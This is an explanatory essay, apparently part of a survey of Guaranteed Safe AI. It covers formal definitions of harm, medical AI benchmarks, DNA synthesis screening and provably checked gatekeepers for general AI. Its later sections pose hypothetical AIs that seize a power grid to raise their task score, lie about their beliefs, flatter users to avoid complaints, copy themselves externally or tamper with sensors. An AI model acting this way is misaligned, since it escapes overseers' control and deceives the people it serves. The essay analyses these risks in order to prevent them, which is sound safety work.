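Choosing the default is a medical and moral decision. Data can show what standard care achieves, but not whether a patient is entitled to it or to something better. Beckers and his co-authors describe an automated system that is more accurate overall than people at reading brain scans but misses one operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a human reader would probably have achieved. The hospital compares it only with what could have happened under its policy of using the more accurate system. Beckers and his co-authors see it as a strength that their definition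 shows exactly where the two sides disagree. That helps in a dispute about responsibility, but a verifier cannot check the advice until somebody has decided which default to use.

The default can also make a system too cautious. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (complete cure), medication keeps a patient stable at 0.5, while surgery has a 90% chance of a complete cure and a 10% chance of killing the patient. Surgery averages 0.9. But if the patient is used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A system that minimises harm would therefore choose the medication. Beckers and his co-authors defend this choice as not risking a bad outcome when a good enough one is certain. But the system would still reject surgery if the risk of death were one in a million, which is much harder to defend.

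### What the formula leaves open

The definition has no term for consent. If a patient knowingly accepts a 1% risk of a stroke from an operation and then has a stroke, the stroke counts as harm under the formula, even if the surgeon was right to operate.

The basic formula also doesn't settle how to weigh one patient's gain against another's loss. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a hospital that could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs. Maximising total utility favours killing him, but minimising harm forbids it if each person's default is their present state of health and the five are already dying. For less extreme cases, they suggest adding up the harm to individuals, with a penalty when the average harm to an identifiable group exceeds the overall average by a set amount. Somebody then has to choose the groups, the amount and the penalty.

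Whether an omission counts as harm also depends on the default. The definition allows a failure to act to count as a cause. Suppose a chatbot fails to tell a man with chest pain to call an ambulance, and he dies. The omission harmed him if the default is the competent advice he could expect, but not if the default is what would have happened without a chatbot.

### Objections and replies

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposed a rival definition of harm that uses a default *action* instead of a default utility. Its main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, so 20% die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The death rates are equal, but doctors prefer treatment 1. With no treatment as the default action, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies would have died anyway. Treatment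 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated.

Beckers and his co-authors object that, with this default, a hospital that treats nobody does no harm. They take a cure as the default and compare all the options at once. Treatment 2 then harms 20%. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% die after it and treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them. By the same reasoning, treatment 1 would harm nobody if treatment 2 did not exist. This is defensible, since doctors should keep up with better treatments, but a proof that a treatment is harmless could become outdated when somebody invents another.

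Richens and colleagues reply that the default action should depend on the question. If guidelines call for treatment 1 and a doctor gives no treatment, the default is treatment 1, and the doctor may have done harm. So under both definitions, a person has to choose the comparison.

Richens and his co-authors also argue that the Beckers definition counts some harmless decisions as harmful. In one example, an officer decides not to try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter shoots the soldier because the officer did not try, but a second sharpshooter would have shot him if the officer had, so the soldier dies either way. Under the definition, however, the modeller can hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire. The rescue then succeeds in the model, so the officer's decision counts as harmful.

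Beckers and his co-authors hold facts fixed because simply comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise can miss a harm. If a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him, most people would say that the heart attack harmed him, although he would have died anyway.

The calculation time can also grow exponentially with the number of variables. The authors expect this to matter little, because most models will be small. That is plausible for a dispute about one operation, but less so for a model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point, and admit that using it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

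### What a model of the body has to predict

Dalrymple and his co-authors point out that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic to a person, because toxicity also depends on the state of the person's cells. Researchers have to infer that state from data.

A model fitted to one patient is often called a *digital twin*. Glucose models fitted to individual people with diabetes are simple examples, but a diagnosis system would need a model that covers every organ for months or years.

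The definition of harm compares what happened to a patient with what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. Nobody can observe both, so better data cannot remove this difficulty. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) illustrates it with an invented trial of treatments for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill. Without treatment, one-sixth of the patients die within a year and the rest still have the latent infection. With strong antibiotics, half are cured with some side effects, and half develop a highly drug-resistant form, which is worse than latent infection but better than death.

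The antibiotics' effect on individual patients depends on what they would have done for those who die without treatment:

- If all of these patients would have been cured, the antibiotics leave half of all patients worse off.
- If all of them would have developed the resistant form, the antibiotics leave only a third worse off.

Both possibilities fit the trial equally well, however many patients take part. A world model that returns a set of probability distributions can include both, and a sound verifier must then base its result on the one in which half the patients are worse off.

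Sawant and Stensrud's main objection is that counting harmed patients can rank treatments in a circle. Their example adds weak antibiotics to a choice between strong antibiotics and no treatment. The weak antibiotics cure one-sixth of patients without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form of the infection. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half. But leaving patients untreated is better than giving them weak antibiotics for at least two-thirds. A hospital that compared the treatments in pairs could therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and leave most patients worse off than if it had done nothing.

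They prefer to compare average utilities. If the six possible outcomes score from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects, all three treatments average 3.5, so there is no circle. The formula in *Quantifying Harm* also avoids the circle when it compares all the options at once, because it gives each treatment a single number. But calculating that number requires knowing how the same patient would have responded to each treatment.

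Giving extra weight to harm can also lead to more deaths, as *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns. Suppose a treatment saves 3 patients in 100 who would have died and kills 2 who would have lived. A rule that gives double weight to deaths caused by the treatment rejects it, so one more patient in 100 dies. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

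A guarantee about harm is sometimes possible with an extra assumption. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers systems that suggest a set of possible answers to a doctor or another decision maker. Such a system does harm if the person would have decided better without it. The paper gives a method for keeping the average harm below a chosen value, provided that people's choices depend on the suggestions in a certain regular way. The guarantee is quantitative, but it applies to the average and compares the system only with the unaided doctor.

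### Testing advice against doctors' checklists

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions. Researchers have no formal specification to check the answers against, so they use *rubrics*, lists of criteria written by doctors.

HealthBench, published by OpenAI, is the best-known test of this kind. Its criteria include whether an answer refers an emergency to a hospital or asks for missing information. An AI model, GPT-4.1, usually grades the answers. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused the criteria to assess 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, with a median of 12 criteria for each. About 70% of the criteria described content that an overview should include, and the rest described content it should avoid.

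To check the marking, 186 doctors made 60,896 judgements about whether an answer met a criterion. At least two doctors judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time. Two doctors marking at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so the doctors' agreement was better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

Borgohain and Mariathas examined why doctors' marks differed. Differences in strictness between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation, the choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Doctors mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split over borderline ones. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Better-written test cases would therefore help, but only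 a little, because missing information explained about 3% of the variation.

If competent doctors mark the same answer differently, the rubric does not define a single specification. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of whether AI recognises how urgent a case is, cites a growing literature that treats such disagreement as information rather than error. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a distribution over specifications. A guarantee could require, for example, that nine in ten doctors would accept the advice.

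### Rating the harm in each recommendation

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) come closer to a specification of harm. They took 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and changed details to protect the patients. They made ten variants of each case, altering details that should not affect the advice. They listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in the 100 cases, and three doctors rated each one from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that omitting the action could harm the patient, and 3 or less means that taking it could. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it so.

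In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to a cancer drug infusion and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a slower infusion with drugs to prevent a reaction, partly because of her wishes, and the paper presents this answer as weaker. Reviewers rated only medical harm, so her willingness to take the risk may not have counted.

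Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources, the advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools did best. Every model did worse on the variants, although the right advice was the same. These figures are not injury rates among real patients. The grader was also strict, and often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it but did not state it.

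The doctors' ratings fell within three adjacent points on the scale for 95.5% of the actions judged appropriate or inappropriate. They agreed much more than the doctors in HealthBench did, but this figure excludes the uncertain actions in the middle of the scale, where disagreement is probably more common. The overall score counts one severe error as much as 24 mild ones. Wu and colleagues chose that weight because it kept the ranking of models stable, which is a sensible way to design a test but doesn't show how patients would weigh the harms.

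AI graders are more reliable on narrow questions than on broad ones. When the NOHARM grader matched advice to listed actions, it agreed with doctors slightly better than the doctors agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of doctors on 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical answers. Their disagreements often involved plausible answers that did not state emergency thresholds or limits on medication.

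*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) planted errors in medical answers and had three AI models mark the original and altered versions against HealthBench rubrics. All three agreed on which version was better, or that the two tied, for only about 38% of pairs. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an earlier study in which AI judges giving absolute scores had almost no agreement (0.04). *No-Harm-Jury* uses a panel of models, but its members can still make the same mistake.

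### Where these tests fall on the scales

HealthBench and NOHARM rank low on all three of Dalrymple and colleagues' scales:

| Part | What the tests use | Level |
|---|---|---|
| World model | No explicit model of the patient's body | 0 of 5 |
| Safety specification | Doctors' criteria in ordinary language, applied by an AI grader | 2 of 7 |
| Verifier | A standard set of test cases | 2 of 10 |

NOHARM's variants bring its verifier closer to level 3, where the tester varies the cases at random. PhysicianBench, described in *InclusionMed* (2026), gives AI agents 100 tasks involving electronic health records. It makes part of the specification more formal, because a program checks some of the results directly in the record. Neither benchmark supplies a world model, so even a perfect score would not be a guarantee.

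### When blocking advice does harm

A gatekeeper could not make medical advice safe just by blocking whatever it fails to verify. Wu et al. found that a policy of doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any AI system they tested. Omissions accounted for over 80% of the systems' severe errors. To catch an omission, a gatekeeper would have to determine what the advice should have contained, which is nearly the same task as giving the advice.

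At present, the gatekeeper is usually a doctor. In a randomised study, Wu and his co-authors gave 101 doctors six cases each, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the doctors' treatment plans, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that the AI had made, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or GPT-5.4's.

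## Biology: screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order DNA by sending a company a sequence written in the letters A, C, G and T, and the company makes the molecule. Some laboratories make their own with a benchtop machine. Companies began to screen orders because someone could use the service to make something harmful. A gatekeeper fits better here than in medicine because refusing an order seldom hurts anyone.

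The dispute over world models has been sharpest about this example, partly because people on both sides have confused two claims:

- A synthesis machine can provably refuse every sequence on a fixed list.
- A synthesis machine can provably refuse every sequence that would do harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues list synthesizers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easy tasks, which need no complex specification or world model. But one of their worked examples has a far broader specification, which requires the system to reject any sequence that people could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health. The world model in that example is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology".

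Tegmark and Omohundro had already made the broad claim more boldly. They argue that if terrorists used AI to design a virus and hired a laboratory to make it, provable safety could stop them at every stage. Design software would not produce anything that wasn't provably safe for humans, and synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explained that "provable" here means the laws of physics make the harm impossible.

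### Refusing a fixed list

An order and each entry on the list are strings of letters. The specification is that the machine never makes a sequence that contains a listed one. A simple program checks each position in the order in turn and refuses the order if a listed sequence starts there. The loop invariant is that no listed sequence starts before the current position.

1. At the start there are no earlier positions, so the invariant is true.
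2. The program moves on only if no listed sequence starts at the current position, so the invariant stays true.
3. When the program reaches the end, the invariant covers the whole order, which is what the specification requires.

This proof does not depend on what the DNA letters do inside a cell, so the verifier can check it without using any biology, although experts needed biology to draw up the list.

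The proof covers only the program, and somebody might tamper with the machine that runs it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want *provable contracts*, in which secure hardware checks a formal rule before a device acts. If sensors detect tampering, the hardware erases the cryptographic keys it needs to operate.

Another difficulty, raised by Dickson (2024) in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that a buyer may have a valid proof about a machine and still not know whether the machine on the bench is the one in the proof. Checking might require dismantling it. Nora Ammann proposes using cryptography to tie the proof certificate to a particular device, although people would still have to trust the hardware. This is a serious engineering problem, much like that of trusting the hardware seL4 runs on, but solving it doesn't require understanding disease.

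### Refusing anything harmful

A DNA strand of just 100 letters has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, possible sequences. No list can cover every one, so a machine that refuses everything harmful has to predict the effects of sequences that are not on the list.

Current models can make some predictions of this kind. Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense, published in 2023, predicts whether changing one building block of a human protein is likely to cause disease. It classified 89% of the 71 million possible changes, using thresholds at which about 90% of its classifications of known cases were correct. That accuracy is useful to geneticists, but a screening system that was wrong one time in ten would guarantee very little. Unfamiliar sequences are also harder to assess than small changes to a human protein. Newer models may well score higher, but high average accuracy on known cases does not guarantee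 a limit on errors in unknown ones.

The broad specification also requires the system to accept sequences with beneficial uses, which can conflict with rejecting harmful ones. The same DNA might help one laboratory develop a vaccine and help somebody else do harm, so the system would have to both accept and reject it. Whether people *could use* a sequence for harm depends on who orders it as well as on the molecule. Dalrymple and his co-authors partly avoid the contradiction by asking the AI to verify that the risk stays below a conservative bound. Somebody then has to choose the bound, and the world model has to include the customers' behavior as well as the chemistry.

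### Dickson's objections

Dickson's most general objection is that proofs about symbols don't establish safety in the world. For example, engineers on the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, used a formal tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about a defective transistor in the computer. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

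This comparison is fair for a machine that must refuse everything harmful, because most of what could go wrong lies outside the software. It is a much weaker objection to a machine that only checks orders against a fixed list, because comparing strings correctly is a large part of that job.

Dickson also argues that biology is too complex to model, because predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one "minimal" cell, which had about two billion atoms and was far simpler than a human cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for a year would cover about 10¹⁸ times as much cell-time, without counting the added complexity of human cells and the interactions between them.

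Even a perfect simulator would need the body's initial state as input, and Dickson doubts that anyone could measure it. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain about one-millionth the size of the whole. The map took years to make and filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would fill about 1.4 million petabytes.

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues mention the problem of starting conditions and recommend inferring the conditions from data, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. Dickson's complaint that they propose no solution is therefore slightly unfair, though they do not show that inference would work for a human body. AI has become much better at finding proofs since Dickson wrote, but this helps less here because somebody still has to measure the cells.

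### Moving the problem into the world model

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that requiring synthesis machines to prove that DNA is safe for humans amounts to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software testing tool, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. After a proof relative to a world model, somebody must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what might go wrong.

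Dalrymple and his co-authors answer the general charge by arguing that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so others can criticise them. They add that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for people to model it too.

Stating assumptions openly is an advantage, but it does not make the model easier to build. If the stated assumption is that nobody knows what a sequence does, the verifier cannot prove that the sequence is safe. The argument from dangerous plans is weak in biology because an attacker needs to be right about only one sequence, while the gatekeeper's model has to be right about every sequence it lets through.

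Tegmark and Omohundro argue that there is no alternative to proof. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that the axioms allow. So if no proof exists that a system is safe, the system is unsafe in some situation that the axioms allow, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find that situation.

The theorem is correct, but axioms can allow things that are impossible in the world. The thermostat cannot be proved safe if its model allows disturbances of 2.5 degrees, even if the real ones never exceed 0.5. Weak axioms cause the same problem in biology. Biologists know too little to prove most harmless sequences safe, so a machine that required proof would refuse nearly every order.

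### Did Dickson attack the right claim?

One commenter on Dickson's essay objected that simulating a body would settle a much stronger claim than the one in the 2024 paper. The paper's example was a machine that cannot make *certain* pathogens.

The commenter is right about that passage. But the paper's longer example covers everything harmful to health, and the 2023 paper calls for designs that are provably safe for humans, so Dickson was attacking something the proponents had proposed. The essay is wrong only if readers take it to rule out the fixed list as well.

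Omohundro largely gives up the broad claim in his answer to Dickson. He concedes that AI cannot yet tell whether a sequence is harmful, and argues that this is a reason for stricter control of synthesis machines. A governing body could cryptographically sign each sequence it judged safe, and the machines would make only sequences with a valid signature. The proof would show that nobody could bypass the signature check.

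This proposal is sensible, and stricter than a list of forbidden sequences, because the machine makes only sequences that someone has approved. The machine also needs no model of the human body. However, the people who sign become part of the trusted base, like the remote assistant who told a Waymo car that there was no active school bus. If they approve a harmful sequence, the machine will make it and the proof will still be valid.

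Omohundro also disputes that proving something about a physical system requires simulating it. Take a weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k. If x is its distance from the resting point and v its speed, its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx².

The force on the weight is −kx, so its acceleration a satisfies ma = −kx. The energy E changes at the rate v(ma + kx), which is therefore zero. Since ½kx² can never exceed E, we know without calculating the weight's path that it can never be farther than √(2E/k) from its resting point, however long it keeps moving. With 1 joule of energy and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, that limit is 10 centimetres.

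The point is correct, and a guarantee does not always require a complete simulation. But the spring has only one variable, and its conserved quantity is enough to answer the question. Biologists have nothing as simple that limits what an arbitrary sequence can do in a body.

### Asking an easier question

Ammann's reply looks for a simpler question in biology. Predicting how many times a particular patient will cough would indeed require an impossible amount of measurement and computing, but to guarantee that a virus will not infect people, it is enough to show that it cannot enter human cells. The model then has to cover only the contact between the virus's proteins and those on the surface of a cell. If there were 20 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, there would be 60,000 pairs to examine, which is a lot of work but far less than simulating 36 trillion cells.

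This is a sound overapproximation, which may raise false alarms but must never miss a real danger. In symbols, let H(s) mean that sequence s can harm people, and let R(s) mean that the model cannot rule out entry into human cells. Refusing every sequence for which R(s) holds is safe if

H(s) implies R(s), for every s.

The test does not have to pass every harmless sequence, and a great many may fail it. Ammann accepts that these would include some useful gene therapies. A gene therapy often has to enter a patient's cells to work, and the test would reject it for entering them.

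This convincingly answers Dickson's demand for a full simulation, but the condition may not be sufficient. For infection, it is sufficient only if the model includes every way into a cell, covers the differences between people, and never underestimates the chance of entry. Nobody has shown that a model meets these requirements, and being right on average would not show it, because the guarantee depends on the cases the model gets wrong.

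The condition is not sufficient to rule out other harms. A toxic substance can injure people without infecting them, and the specification in Dalrymple and colleagues' longer example includes toxic chemicals. A test based on human cells would not cover diseases of crops or livestock either. For these harms, H(s) can be true while R(s) is false. Ammann's condition might support the claim "this virus will not infect people", but "this DNA is safe" would need separate models for the other harms.

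Ammann also has a plan to recover some of the useful sequences. Researchers would look for an antibody to neutralise each potentially dangerous protein, and machines would block only the sequences for which no antibody could work. Hospitals would be able to make the antibodies when needed, and a monitoring network would watch for outbreaks. Ammann says this is too hard for current technology. The plan would also change the guarantee from nobody being able to catch the disease to doctors being able to treat it in time, so the world model would have to include laboratories, hospitals and the monitoring network.

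### The rules in late 2026

Screening developed without any of this theory. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a series of reactive steps that followed the chemical synthesis of a virus in 2002. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software for companies to use voluntarily.

In April 2024 the US government published a framework that made federal research funding conditional on buying from suppliers that followed its screening rules. An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. On 5 November 2026 the government issued a new national policy. Federally funded researchers must now buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from officially approved suppliers, according to a Chinese news report,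 *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). The suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen orders for sequences of concern. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027, and the standards agency NIST is responsible for implementing them.

The policy applies to researchers with federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend screening to researchers without it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter asking for such a law, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI as well as by leaders of companies that make DNA.

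The European Commission has included gene-synthesis screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to the American campaign group ARI (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses initiatives in the United Kingdom and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules may spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to the American market.

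These rules are much closer to the fixed list than to the broad claim. Experts decide which sequences cause concern, and software looks for them. Suppliers also check customers to learn who wants the DNA, which no model of a molecule could show. None of this is a proof. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, which are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Reaching those targets would make misuse harder, but they are success rates for an industry and set no upper limit on the probability of harm.

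Monrad and colleagues also want suppliers and governments to limit what they disclose so that a malicious customer cannot easily tell which supplier might let an order through. This is hard to reconcile with Guaranteed Safe AI, in which outsiders should be able to inspect the specifications. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might resolve the conflict. Ammann suggests using such proofs for safety properties. A supplier could prove to a regulator that it had checked an order against the current list without disclosing the order or the list.

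## General-purpose AI behind a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper for a DNA synthesizer has to check only one kind of request. The most ambitious version of Guaranteed Safe AI puts a gatekeeper in front of a general-purpose AI, possibly one more intelligent than any person. This AI might propose a water system, a drug trial or a piece of advice. In the version Omohundro describes in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the AI must submit a formal proof with each solution, and the gatekeeper blocks any solution without a valid proof.

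Ammann has in mind AI systems that are capable enough to be dangerous to talk to directly, because they might exploit human psychology or copy themselves to other computers, but that cannot discover new laws of physics by computation alone. Such discoveries could make the world model wrong.

### Specifying the absence of catastrophe

In 2023 Dalrymple set out a plan of this kind, then called the Open Agency Architecture. People would specify that no catastrophe happens and add a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, rather than try to specify everything they value. This would give them more time to work on the harder problem of human values. Even "no catastrophe" takes a lot of work to formalise, because somebody has to connect human concepts to the physical processes that an AI can affect.

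People would review the world model and the specification rather than the AI's plan, which might be too complicated for anyone to check. Dalrymple expects the world model and the specification to be far simpler. The AI would submit its plan as a fairly small neural network, with a proof. Limiting the network's size leaves less room to hide anything else in it.

The scoring of plans needs care. Suppose the AI has to supply a city with clean water, and its score is the probability of success. One plan repairs the pumps and has a 98.5% chance of working. Another also takes control of the electricity grid and has a 99.9% chance. An AI that maximises the score will take the grid, since extra power nearly always helps a little. Dalrymple proposed several remedies:

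- Cap the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%. Both plans then score the same.
- Score the whole course of events, including the AI's own actions, so that a good result cannot excuse any means of reaching it.
- Subtract points when the world diverges from what would have happened without powerful AI.
- Build in a shutdown timer, so that any power the AI gains has to pay off quickly.

The penalty for divergence can reward the AI for interfering with people. If clean water attracts new residents, for example, the AI can bring the world closer to the forecast by keeping them out. Dalrymple proposes leaving human decisions as Knightian uncertainty. The model then contains many things people might do, and the AI has to limit the largest divergence that could result. Dalrymple expects the best way to do so is not to interfere with people.

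Critics asked how anyone would measure divergence, since everything the AI does will have side effects that spread through the world. The measure would have to permit a water system that changes thousands of lives but rule out a propaganda campaign. One reader suggested computing the score as though the variables the AI should leave alone had kept their expected values. The AI would then gain nothing by controlling those variables, but it would also have no reason to protect them.

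A time limit also leaves room for harm after the deadline. An AI could meet a one-year specification by draining the groundwater and leaving the city dry in the second year. The specification therefore has to cover the state of the world when the task ends, which requires some of the long-term judgement that a short task otherwise avoids.

Another critic doubted that a verifier could handle so large a model. Dalrymple replied that a verifier can find sound bounds in finite time even for a model with infinitely many states, but the bounds may be too loose to justify approving the proposed plan. The plan would then stay in the box, which would be disappointing but not disastrous. Dalrymple thought the hard part was creating a framework for building world models out of compatible pieces. Before a later change of view, Dalrymple gave the whole approach about a 30% chance of working in time.

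### Weighing many theories of the world

Bengio would instead use many rival theories of the world, each weighted by its probability given the data, to estimate the chance that an action will do harm. An exact calculation is usually infeasible, so Dalrymple and colleagues describe two approximations. One is to train a neural network to produce theories in proportion to their probability, and the other is to keep a large sample of theories and revise it as data arrive. Both should approach the right probabilities as computing power grows. Choosing theories that keep their meaning when translated into ordinary language and back would make them easier for people to read.

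Suppose three theories make different predictions about one action:

| Theory | Probability that the theory is true | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is about 1.1%, but the chance is 90% if theory C is true, so the average is not a safe upper limit. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) therefore proposes searching for the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

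In a simple version of the bound, p is the probability the system assigns to the true theory before it sees any data, and w is the probability it assigns to that theory later.

1. Bad luck can lower w for a while, but data that would lower it a lot are rare, precisely because the theory is true. The average value of 1/w therefore never rises above its starting value, 1/p.
2. It follows that the chance that 1/w ever reaches 1/(δp) is at most δ, where δ is a small number that people choose.
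3. So with a probability of at least 1 − δ, w stays above δp for ever.

The gatekeeper can therefore ignore every theory whose probability is below δp. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true chance of harm ≤ the highest chance of harm under any remaining theory.

If p is 1% and δ is 5%, the cut-off is 0.05%. All three theories in the table meet it, so the bound is 90% and the gatekeeper blocks the action. The bound does not require the future to resemble the past, as long as the true theory describes how things change.

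It does require the true theory to be on the list, and people to know a minimum for p. The computer also has to get the probabilities right, and every theory has to yield an answer about harm. The 2024 experiment met these conditions with a toy gambling machine that explodes when it pays out too much, where the possible theories were few enough to weigh exactly. Meeting them with theories of the whole world would be much harder. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

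Even an exact calculation could be too cautious, because with a cut-off of 0.05%, up to 2,000 theories can each block an action. A sceptic in the online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues asked how anyone would do anything while being conservative over a million models. Skalse replied that theories can differ in the details and still agree about what matters. Nobody can guess the floor plan of a randomly chosen building, but it almost certainly has a door. This answer works well for ordinary actions but less well for unfamiliar ones, where one plausible theory in a thousand may well predict a disaster.

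The sceptic also doubted that the Bayesian method adds much. Neural networks often learn the wrong pattern. For example, a network trained to recognise different types of tank may have learned to tell day from night instead. If the system's starting probabilities favour ordinary neural networks, many of its theories will share that mistake. Skalse agreed that such a system would eventually behave much like a large group of separately trained networks, but said it might be more efficient, allow easier proofs and offer a better way to reason about very rare events. Skalse had also been sceptical until a conversation with Bengio, and called these advantages speculative until there is a concrete algorithm to analyse.

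### "Never gives harmful advice"

Dalrymple and his co-authors ask how one would formalise the rule that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. The obvious way is to require that nobody who follows the advice comes to harm. This needs a formal definition of harm and also a very detailed world model, because "Take a walk every evening" is good advice for most people but bad for someone who lives beside an unlit road.

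A *proxy* for harm is something that usually accompanies harm but is easier to measure, such as complaints. People who receive bad advice normally complain more. But an AI that searches for advice that draws few complaints may find advice whose damage appears only years later, or flattery that stops people from complaining at all. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

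Searching through more answers can make a harmful one much more likely to be chosen. Suppose one possible answer in 10,000 is harmful but gets a perfect score from the proxy, and no harmless answer scores as high. A chatbot that picks an answer at random will pick one of these harmful answers once in 10,000 times. If it generates 10,000 answers and picks the one with the highest score, the chance rises to 63%. With 100,000 answers, it is more than 99.99%. The proxy is the same in each case, and it would have looked almost perfect in a test on randomly chosen answers.

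Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require a specification that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. This removes one source of pressure, but an AI that is trying to be useful will still search among the plans that pass, and some of them may pass only because of a flaw in the specification.

Learning the specification from people is also hard, because many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, even with unlimited data. For example, a man who always orders the cheapest dish may be short of money or may just like that dish. The results also depend heavily on what the modeller assumes about how people choose, and the learned specification is usually another neural network that nobody can interpret.

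Another possible rule forbids the AI from giving advice it *believes* to be harmful. This rule relies on the AI's own knowledge of the world, so the verifier has to find out what the AI believes. Asking the AI doesn't help if it might lie, and nobody has a reliable way to read its beliefs from the network's internal workings. A second network trained to report those beliefs might instead learn to predict what its human trainers would say, and the difference would show only where the trainers are wrong. Researchers call the general problem *eliciting latent knowledge*.

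The sceptic thinks that nearly all the interesting work is here. If people could extract all the relevant information from a good predictive model, they could judge harm themselves, case by case, and would hardly need a formal definition. Skalse is not optimistic about extracting that information from a network trained only to predict raw observations, but suggests two other ways to build the model. Developers could train a network from the start to predict the particular variables in the definition of harm, or people and language models could write a readable model together. The sceptic replied that the first option depends entirely on how the network behaves in situations unlike its training. That is correct, and a proof about the network's predictions would not settle that question.

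A rule about beliefs would also permit every honest mistake. An AI that is sincerely wrong about a drug interaction satisfies it perfectly.

### Is predicting harm as hard as predicting everything?

In defence of Guaranteed Safe AI, Skalse argued that a world model needs to predict only the variables in the specification. A sceptic compared this to building a model that predicts only the text of scientific papers, and only in lower case. Such a model would need nearly all the knowledge required to predict all text, since scientific papers can discuss anything, even though its task sounds narrower.

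The comparison fits harmful advice well, because a person's health can depend on almost anything. It is a poor fit for some other specifications, such as Skalse's examples "the AI will never copy itself to an external computer", "never communicate outside this trusted channel" and "never tamper with this sensor". A model of the computer, the channel or the sensor could be enough for these, at least if the AI cannot act through people.

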